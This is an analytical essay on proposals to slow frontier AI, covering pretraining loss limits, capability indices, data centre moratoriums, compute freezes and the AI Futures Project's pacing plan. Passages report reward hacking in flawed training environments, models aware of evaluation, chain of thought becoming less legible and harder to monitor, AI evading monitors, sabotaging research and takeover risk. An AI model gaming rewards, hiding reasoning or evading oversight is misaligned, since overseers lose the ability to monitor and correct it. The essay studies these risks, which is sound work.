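Kaplan thinks a capabilities index is harder to game, because customers and staff care about the abilities it measures. To lower its score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. This underrates the possibility that a company could test a strong model in a poor harness or with a small token budget, then sell it with a good harness and a large budget. AISI's experiments with token limits and the harness experiments showed how much such choices can change a score. An index would be a reliable limit only if someone other than the developer set the test conditions and updated them as harnesses improved.

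### Would a limit push companies toward riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is that companies could shift training from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They could take smaller, cheaper base models and apply far more reinforcement learning to them. They could even move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. Such a shift is practical, since Cursor put 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model into its own additional training.

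Kaplan believes this would make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, a model may learn to seek a high score instead of doing the job. Heavy optimisation makes this behaviour worse. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan also argues that a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training.

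To support this, he published scores from automated alignment audits of four models given the same round of post-training. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, which may be why it behaved better. The four models had different bases but similar post-training, whereas Kaplan's argument concerns companies that would combine a weaker base with much more reinforcement learning. A direct test would compare two equally capable models, one built mainly by pretraining and the other mainly by reinforcement learning, but the four models don't include such a pair.

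Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's opposite worry, that models may become harder to monitor without a cap on pretraining. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the models companies use as monitors also improve with pretraining. He concludes that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk.

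Which company is right depends on whether monitors can improve fast enough to make up for models needing to write down less. Neither has published evidence that settles this.

### Kaplan's additional measures

Kaplan wants to keep pretraining loss as an early warning. He would add three things for companies to track:

- overall ability after all training, measured by an index such as ECI
- the model's ability to evade monitoring, measured by internal tests built for the purpose
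- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people are still involved in the work

The first of these measures would detect reinforcement learning, and the third could detect a better harness that a company uses for its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports a snapshot of how much of Anthropic's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. None of these measures would cover a harness that an outsider writes for a model after its release.

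He ties the measurements to two procedures. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to. After training a new frontier model, a company would also wait some days before using it for AI research, to give evaluators time to assess it. Dario Amodei had suggested this waiting period shortly before.

This scheme is broader than a loss limit but also vaguer. Kaplan explains why loss is a poor measure to base a limit on, but doesn't propose a value of any other measure at which companies should stop. An index score of 190, for example, would be as arbitrary as a loss of 0.70 until somebody connected it to a particular danger.

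### How fast would models improve at a fixed loss?

If reinforcement learning and other methods continue under a cap, it helps to know how much progress they bring on their own. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using open-weight models because anyone can download their weights and measure their perplexity.

He took every reasoning model with a published ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the base models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than anything the models had trained on, and corrected for their different tokens. Then he fitted an equation of this form:

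ECI score = *a* + *b* × (log-perplexity of the base model) + *c* × (release date)

The important number here is *c*, the expected difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimates *c* at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

Over roughly the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The 6.9 figure is 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held under a cap, the improvement that now takes one year would take a little under two. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but this reflects only the central estimate. At the ends of the interval, a cap would reduce the speed by 65% or 25%.

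The result was about the same for all three kinds of text, which weakens Ord's objection that a test on code favours recent models. But the estimate has other weaknesses. It uses only 19 models, several of them from the same companies. Base models also tend to get better over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of perplexity from that of release date. Ivanov also compares a trend across all 19 models with a trend among only the best ones.

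He isn't sure that the result applies to closed frontier models, especially under a real cap, when companies could make progress only through post-training and inference compute. They would presumably move staff and chips into that work, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But progress could also slow down, because developers of open-weight models can distil stronger closed models, and some of the 6.9 points may come from this. If a cap held back the closed models too, these developers would have less to copy. Rush's finding that a better base model gains more from reinforcement learning also suggests that progress could slow, since a capped base might give diminishing returns.

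OpenAI's history also suggests that pretraining's share of progress changes over time. Between GPT-4o and o3, nearly all the improvement came while pretraining loss stayed constant. A cap set at GPT-4o's level in 2024 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and then made little difference until OpenAI's new base models of 2026. Since then, pretraining has probably contributed much more, so a cap would restrict more.

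The 52% covers everything that improved over the period apart from the base model's perplexity, including large reinforcement learning runs, better training data and longer reasoning. Some of that takes many chips, and a limit on computing power could affect it, so the 52% also doesn't measure how much progress needs little computing power. Ivanov's equation has no term for the harness either. His estimate wasn't designed to detect gains from rewriting a finished model's harness, as in the experiments that more than doubled a small model's score on office work.

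### Keeping the limit without an enforcer

Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually. A company can easily tell whether it is complying. It can forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, plan the run to end just short of the limit, and monitor the loss during training.

Its competitors can't see any of this. Companies usually keep their base models and their strongest finished models internal. When Kaplan wrote, Anthropic had an internal model that scored seven points higher than its best public model on Anthropic's own index. A rival also couldn't infer a broken promise from an impressive new product, since o3 was far better than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A company that crossed the limit could claim that the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

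The companies would first need a common way to measure loss. OpenAI's 0.732 and Anthropic's 0.225 come from different private texts, and neither company can check the other's figure. Ivanov's method suggests a solution for closed models. An outside evaluator could collect new text after a model finished training, run the test on the company's premises and report only whether the result was above the limit. The company would have to trust the evaluator, but would reveal very little to its competitors.

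Secrecy is an obstacle. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. When METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. A yes-or-no answer about a loss limit would be easier to release, but readers would need details of the training method to judge whether the company had gamed the test, and companies prefer to hide those details.

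AI companies have shown some signs of willingness to cooperate. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing its own in 12 days, though no law required either company to publish. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Altman has pointed to a White House accord under which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards, and thinks discussing perplexity could contribute to it. But a common limit would need more participants. After Anthropic published its curve, people were still asking Google to do the same.

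A limit also hurts some companies more than others. The leader has to stop first, while everyone else can go on pretraining until they catch up. The leader might accept this if it expected to stay ahead through reinforcement learning and better harnesses, or if it feared the next model more than losing its lead. A company in second place would have good reason to support the limit until it reached the limit itself.

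By then it might also be deciding for itself whether it could go further. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company may cross a limit once it understands and monitors its models well enough. A company that makes this judgment itself will be most tempted to lower the standard when it has a lot to lose by waiting. Companies could reduce this temptation by writing down the required tests before anyone reaches the limit and letting an outside evaluator decide who has passed. At OpenAI's recent rate of progress, they would have to do that within a few months.

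## Freezing computing power while research continues

A limit on pretraining loss depends on a number that only the developer can measure. Outsiders can check data centres much more easily, because they are huge buildings and the largest use as much electricity as a city. In 2026 American politicians, from town councils to Congress, tried to stop companies from building more of them. If they succeeded everywhere, the stock of AI chips would stop growing, but researchers could keep improving the methods that run on those chips.

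### Who wants to stop construction, and how far they have got

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including projects already under way. The ban would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with equipment typical of AI work, such as liquid cooling or server racks that can draw 20 kilowatts. Existing data centres could keep running.

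The ban has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws under which the government approves AI products before release, workers share in the economic gains, and new data centres neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. One of those laws would also have to end the ban explicitly. Until then, the United States would block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for American companies to expand abroad instead.

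In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up". Many supporters seem to care at least as much about electricity prices and water.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The last action listed for the House bill is its referral to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on one of them, supports a national moratorium. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members urged passage of the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Both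 versions will expire with the current Congress in January, so supporters would have to introduce them again. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto them if they passed.

States and towns have gone further. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres. It lasts for up to a year and applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Data Center Watch counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres (*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium there until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock,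 *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). More than 100 local communities had moratoriums by March. By mid-November, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them limiting development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

A company that can't build in New York can build in another state, so local bans will do little to limit the country's total computing power unless most places adopt them. Even the federal bill might not freeze that total, because it doesn't define "upgrading". Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as upgrading, but a company could dispute this in court. If it won, it could keep adding computing power inside the same buildings.

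Companies could also do larger training runs on their existing chips by running fewer experiments. A developer that uses most of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make its largest training run several times bigger this way.

### Effective compute, with and without new chips

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, relative to a base year. If a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

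Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year and efficiency threefold. These numbers are illustrative, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 for compute, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one of 3 for efficiency. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If training compute stops growing, effective compute still grows threefold a year.

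A model's performance tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the two growth rates should be compared by their logarithms. The logarithm of 3 is 44% of the logarithm of 12, so progress would continue at 44% of its former speed. Progress that used to take a year would take about 2.3 years.

That is only true if methods go on improving threefold a year without any growth in computing power. If they slow down, the freeze restrains a lot more:

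| Yearly gain from methods during the freeze | Speed compared with before | Time for one year of the old progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 44% | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 times | 26% | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 times | 7% | 13.6 years |

Freezing computing power would probably slow AI progress, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs and because researchers need chips to find and test new methods.

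### Methods that need large training runs

An earlier study had estimated that pretraining methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of this gain by replacing parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, together improved it by only a factor of 7.9.

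Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of training runs in 2017. A later change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text also helps more in large runs.

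In one reconstruction, the total gain over an LSTM had reached a factor of 3,360 by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new division of compute a factor of 3.7, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88% of the gain.

Training methods seemed to improve every year after 2017 when measured against an LSTM, largely because one invention, the transformer, became more valuable as companies built bigger clusters. If a freeze had stopped the clusters from growing in 2017, most of this apparent improvement would not have happened.

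The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models are many thousands of times bigger. The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000 it was meant to explain, although other research suggests that figure may be about ten times too high.

Forethought, a research organisation, calculates what the results imply if compute stays constant, using somewhat different figures from an earlier version of the paper. By its calculation, methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5 times a year, as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, methods would have improved only 155-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. Nearly all of that 155-fold improvement comes from the transformer, so methods would improve far less during a freeze without an invention of that size.

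Forethought suspects that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Their paper counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a fixed factor of two. Other studies put the factor at 7 or 20 in larger runs, and rising with scale. Reinforcement learning may also need scale, because a model must succeed at some tasks before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this properly.

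DeepSeek-V3 is often cited as an example of progress without many chips. US export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best hardware, and the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours. That is still a large run, though Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also points out that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

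This evidence doesn't prove that progress on methods would stall if computing power stopped growing. A freeze in 2027 would hold training runs at around 10^26 FLOP or more, rather than 10^18. Forethought argues that each new scale makes new methods possible, and researchers may have found only a few of those that work at today's scale. If so, past progress is a poor guide to progress under a freeze, and estimates based on it could be too high or too low.

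Scale-dependence makes a freeze on chips look better than the opposite policy of letting computing power grow while slowing research on methods. Forethought discusses one such plan, *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Good methods become easier to notice as runs get bigger. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, somebody would notice even a badly built one, because it would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100.

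### How much research depends on experiments

A cap on the largest training runs leaves researchers free to run as many small experiments as they like, while a freeze on chips limits those experiments too. People who argue about "pausing compute" often have only one of these policies in mind.

In one forum debate, a participant argued that better methods come from many small runs, with a big run only at the end to apply what was learned, and that even a permanent ban on larger runs would therefore at most double the time to advanced AI. Another replied that algorithmic progress itself takes a lot of compute, used for trial and error. Both could be right, because each small run uses little compute but a company does a great many of them.

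The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to the view that ideas matter most. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Muon, a training method invented for the contest, is now widely used. Still, a method that works in a two-minute run may fail in a three-month one, and a developer has to pay for larger tests to find out.

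The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI research from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, can be used to estimate how much a compute freeze would slow progress. With the settings of one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI fully automates coding in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.3 years later. If the compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, automated coding arrives in 2039. The wait from the start of the freeze grows from about three years to twelve, so progress over that stretch is about four times slower. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years.

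The reasoning behind the result goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies' compute for experiments now grows about threefold a year, and the model expects this to slow to twofold by 2030. Surveys and interviews suggest that ten times as much compute yields about 2.5 times as much effective research. Growth in compute therefore adds between 30% and 55% to research effort each year.
2. Human labour doubles every year, slowing to growth of 1.5 times by 2030. But extra people help less than extra chips. A hundred times as many coders would only double or triple research effort, so growth in labour adds 10% to 20% a year.
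3. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. In a freeze, that growth falls to 30% of its former rate.
4. Methods don't slow down at once, because researchers keep the chips they already have. Over the first 12 years or so, methods improve at about half their old speed on average.
5. Methods contribute roughly half of all AI progress, and larger training runs contribute the rest. A freeze takes away the contribution from larger runs and halves the contribution from methods, which leaves about a quarter.

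The estimate of a quarter is close to the 26% in the table for methods that improve 1.9-fold a year. The two estimates rest on different evidence, so their agreement is mildly encouraging, but it could easily be luck. The least certain step is the survey figure of 2.5. Nobody has tested it by giving a frontier company ten times as many chips, or a tenth as many, and measuring the effect on its research. The simplified calculation also ignores automation.

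The length of the delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, automated coding in the model is delayed only from 2030 to March 2031, because companies have two more years of chips by then and little progress remains to be made. A 2029 freeze may be more realistic in American politics, since Trump is due to leave office that January. If coding is already closer to full automation than the default date of 2030 implies, a freeze in 2027 would also come late. Some forum participants expect governments to act only after AI has put large numbers of people out of work, when even a small advance in methods might be enough to automate AI research.

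A late freeze still slows the progress that follows. In the 2029 run, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes four years instead of 1.3.

### AI researchers that share the same chips

Once AI systems do the research, chips are needed to run both the researchers and their experiments. According to one forum estimate, methods would improve about half as fast if human researchers had only a fifth of their present compute, but 3.5 times more slowly if the researchers were AI systems and their compute were cut by the same proportion, because the cut would also reduce the number of researchers.

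A freeze lets a company keep all its chips, and more efficient models let it run more AI researchers on them every year. Those researchers may then find further efficiencies, which would let the company run still more of them. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. The loop will stall for lack of chips if the best methods need ever larger training runs, but if today's scale has made many new methods possible, thousands of AI researchers might find them very fast.

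METR has proposed a measure of how useful AI agents are in this kind of work that includes the cost of their compute. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget and the human above it, because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. From the interviews, it estimated that a 1% improvement in speed takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, for their own running costs and for experiments on 32 chips, and let them work for as long as five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The best two did better:

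| Model | Improvement in speed | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a person could find a 1% speed-up for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The contest's maintainer thought about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth keeping, and described the changes as mostly adjusting settings.

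In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, or several thousand dollars for an improvement of about 1%. The two human record-holders had spent around $300 on chips per record. A freeze would make chips scarcer and more expensive, which would hurt researchers who need many experiments more than those who need few. In mid-2026, it would therefore have hurt AI agents more than people.

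This could change quickly. METR blames part of the waste on its own harness, which gave the agents constant access to all 32 chips. A harness that made agents think longer before each experiment would be a low-compute improvement and would directly weaken the freeze. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the two curves will never cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI R&D.

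### Improvements that need hardly any chips

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a moratorium would restrain only pretraining, post-training and inference compute. Harnesses, skill files and the digital environment could still improve, since they consist mostly of text and ordinary software. The author nonetheless likes moratoriums because they are simple and enforceable, and data centres are so large that other countries could check for them.

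The author expects a lot from verification tools, which catch an agent's failures so that it can try again. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers such as Lean already do this for some work, but they were designed for people, and nobody has yet fully adapted them to agents. Skill files are another source of gains, and the post cites early evidence that those written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. The author is more doubtful about large teams of agents, after trying to set some up and getting mostly chaos.

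The post also concedes several points to the other side:

- The largest gains probably come early, and prompt writing may already be levelling off. Even if everything works, a fixed model might become two or three times as capable, not ten times.
- Scarce chips would limit how many harnesses and skill files people could test.
- Teams of agents may only work well with smarter models than today's, and a moratorium would delay those.

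The guess of two to three times is hard to interpret because the post gives no unit for capability. If it means the equivalent of two to three times as much training compute, the gain is modest. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it doubles in about three months and triples in about five, so a freeze of several years would easily outweigh the gain. If it means that agents could do two or three times as much of the work that people now do, the effect on jobs could be very large, even without a new model. The experiments with rewritten harnesses suggest that both readings are partly right, since small models gained a great deal on routine office work and strong models gained little on software engineering.

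The author concludes that a moratorium would greatly reduce the chance of explosive self-improvement, but might not prevent agents that are more productive than large parts of the population. It could therefore reasonably satisfy people who are worried about self-improvement, but protecting jobs would require other measures as well. This may be why Sanders's bill would lift the ban only if workers are protected.

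### Who gains when methods improve

Better methods help companies with few chips as well as those with many. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. Leaders benefit from this too, so they usually stay ahead while everyone else reaches the leaders' earlier level.

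In their basic model, everyone's investment stays constant over time. This is unrealistic in normal years, when the biggest companies expand fastest, but it fits a freeze quite well. In a simple example, a leading company has 100 units of compute, a smaller company has 10 and a hobbyist has 1, and some dangerous capability takes 300 units with today's methods. The table shows how long each would need to reach it.

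| | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| Smaller company | 3.1 years | 5.3 years |
| Hobbyist | 5.2 years | 8.9 years |

If a freeze slows progress in methods, it also lengthens the gap between the first company and the next, in this example from 2.1 years to 3.6. Pilz and colleagues think governments and companies should use this gap to prepare defences, for example by fixing security flaws before many more people have the tools to exploit them. A longer gap would therefore be valuable in itself.

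The real gap could be wider or narrower. Methods that work best at large scale would widen it, because they help the leader more than the hobbyist. Better chips could narrow it, since the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has been doubling about every two years. During a moratorium on data centres, a hobbyist could keep buying better chips while the leading company had to keep using its existing ones. The gap also narrows if performance reaches a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful for the task. More accurate recognition of handwritten digits, for example, has had little practical value since the early 2000s.

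### Would AI catch up after the freeze?

Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang, in which unused potential builds up during a pause and AI then jumps ahead faster than anyone can handle when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out what has to be true for this to happen. The restriction must end suddenly or companies must find a way around it, and the companies must be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of continuing at the old rate from where they stopped.

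Whether companies can catch up depends partly on what the government restricted. At the earlier growth rates, the chips available to the leading company would normally grow 64-fold in three years. If the government capped only the size of training runs for that long, the company could keep buying chips and improving its methods. When the cap ended, it could start a run 64 times larger than its last one and return to the old trend within months. One forum participant thinks a pause of this kind would produce about 90% of the overhang that critics fear.

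If the government had stopped data centre construction, most of those chips wouldn't be running anywhere. Methods would have improved, but the company would still have only 1/64 of the hardware it would have had without the freeze. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the shortfall would never close, and AI would stay about 1.7 years behind where it would have been. If methods had improved only 1.9-fold a year during the freeze, the delay would be about 2.2 years.

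A moratorium on construction could still create a smaller overhang. Developers could buy land, arrange power and order chips while they waited. When New York's moratorium began, large electricity users, including data centres, were seeking grid connections for a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts, and many would presumably still want them when it ended. Chipmakers would keep designing better chips, so the new data centres would be faster than the ones companies had planned. Researchers might also have found methods that help only in larger runs, and those gains would arrive with the new hardware.

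Other forces would hold companies back. A developer learns a lot from one training run that it needs for the next, so a company that skipped a size might waste much of its compute. Progress also leads to more progress, because new models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and data from users, and AI tools speed up research. A company that had stood still for three years would have missed some of these benefits. Chipmakers might also invest less if their largest customers stopped buying. They failed to keep up with demand even during the boom, which suggests they are cautious about building new factories.

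AI Impacts thinks there would be partial catch-up, but doesn't know how much. There is no good historical precedent. AI Impacts rejects the claim that any slowdown must backfire, because a restriction that lasts or ends gradually produces no sudden jump.

An extra year helps safety researchers more when they have powerful models to study and dangerous ones are close. A three-year delay could be worse than none if AI then suddenly leaps past the dangerous stage. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan how a ceiling on computing power will end before they impose it, for instance by raising it in steps or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs.

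The Sanders bill does this only in part. It would require federal approval of AI products before release, but a company could still use a large new model internally. It would also lift the ban on construction everywhere at once. Congress could avoid a rush to build by permitting a fixed amount of new capacity each year after the moratorium ended. It would have less control if the moratorium ended early, because a court struck the law down or a foreign breakthrough frightened Congress into repealing it. Every company with land, power and chips ready would then start building at the same time.

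## The United States slowing its own companies without China

A moratorium on data centres would limit how many chips American companies have, but not how they use them. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies could keep buying chips, but the federal government would restrict how they use them to build better AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the plan in about a week in August 2026, just after the employees' letter, and calls it tentative.

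The group mainly wants to reduce existential risk, the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes power from it. It would like China to slow down too, but thinks the United States could start alone. The plan has four options:

- a temporary pause, with all computing power reserved for customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models in AI research
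- a limit on the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company

The group would start with the pause, the easiest to set up, then pick either the minimum shares or the rule on older models, and work toward the risk limit, which it thinks would be best if competent people ran it. It is confident that strong restrictions should begin by about the time AI fully automates coding, which it defines as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strong restrictions today, but all of them want trial runs now.

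### Reserving every chip for customers

During the pause, a company could use its chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. It would keep earning money but couldn't train a frontier model. The rule would be fairly simple to enforce, because any internal job would break it and an inspector wouldn't need to judge the job's purpose. OpenAI's pause in July was much narrower, since it allowed smaller training runs and other research.

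The group points out that the pause would not stop all progress, because a company could generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the pause ended, and human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The pause would also stop safety experiments that need chips, and an exception for those would force inspectors to decide which research counts as safety. The group sees the pause as a temporary measure until the government can introduce rules under which training can resume.

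### Dividing up a company's chips

The longer-lasting version would let companies do some research. They would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. As an illustration, take a company with a million chips that now uses 40% of them for customers:

| Use | Before | Under the minimum shares |
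|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Other research and training | 550,000 | 50,000 |

The company has 91% fewer chips for private work on better models. If its largest training run used to take three months on 100,000 chips, the same run would now take six months and leave no chips for experiments.

The real cut would be smaller, because safety research also produces ideas for better models. The group assumes these ideas are worth another 5% of computing power, so the company would in effect have 100,000 chips for improving its models, 5.5 times fewer than before. By the forum estimate described earlier, a cut of about that size would make methods improve half as fast if people did the research, and even more slowly if AI systems did it.

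The minimums are percentages, so they restrain a company less as it grows. If this company's stock of chips tripled every year, its private research would be using 550,000 chips again in a little over two years. The group would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

Publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from other research. A company that used its safety allowance to build better models would use up its own allowance on gains it had to share with every competitor. But if it had to publish everything, it might keep its best code out of safety experiments, making them less relevant to its real products. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%. Companies would publish all results and most of the code, except details such as a model's architecture, and the minimum would rise to 25% only once the arrangement was working.

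A company could also cheat by having a customer buy access to its model, generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and send back the graded results. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from customers. It thinks heavy penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the shares, but would prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company.

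The group's biggest concern about fixed shares is that most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

The rule on older models comes closer to that. AI systems could help with AI research only if they had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a better model every three months, its researchers would be working with a model three generations old. If AI research sped up until a new model arrived every month, that model would be nine generations old. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving itself fastest, and someone who doubts that this will happen has little reason to object to it. In the group's forecasting model, progress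 under this rule is faster than under the minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower at high levels.

The rule would also give the public access to new models before their developers used them for research, and it would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Auditors would have to look at what AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks they could learn this with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. It says it has studied this option less closely than the others.

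Anthropic has adopted a much milder rule of the same kind. In November it promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training, about a twentieth of the nine months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for a legal speed limit on AI improving AI. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement might run through six more generations of Claude before it reached a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*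 (2026).

### A monthly limit on risk

Chips and model ages are only stand-ins for danger, so the group's preferred rule would limit danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month.

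The 1% comes from a rough calculation. The group supposes that AI at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from automated coding to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover, and that regulation could cut that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk comes to 0.94% per company per month. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, keeping the total risk at 40% would require a limit of 0.57%.

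The group calls its own limit of 1% a month enormously high. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the maximum one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure that American aviation rules allow per flight hour.

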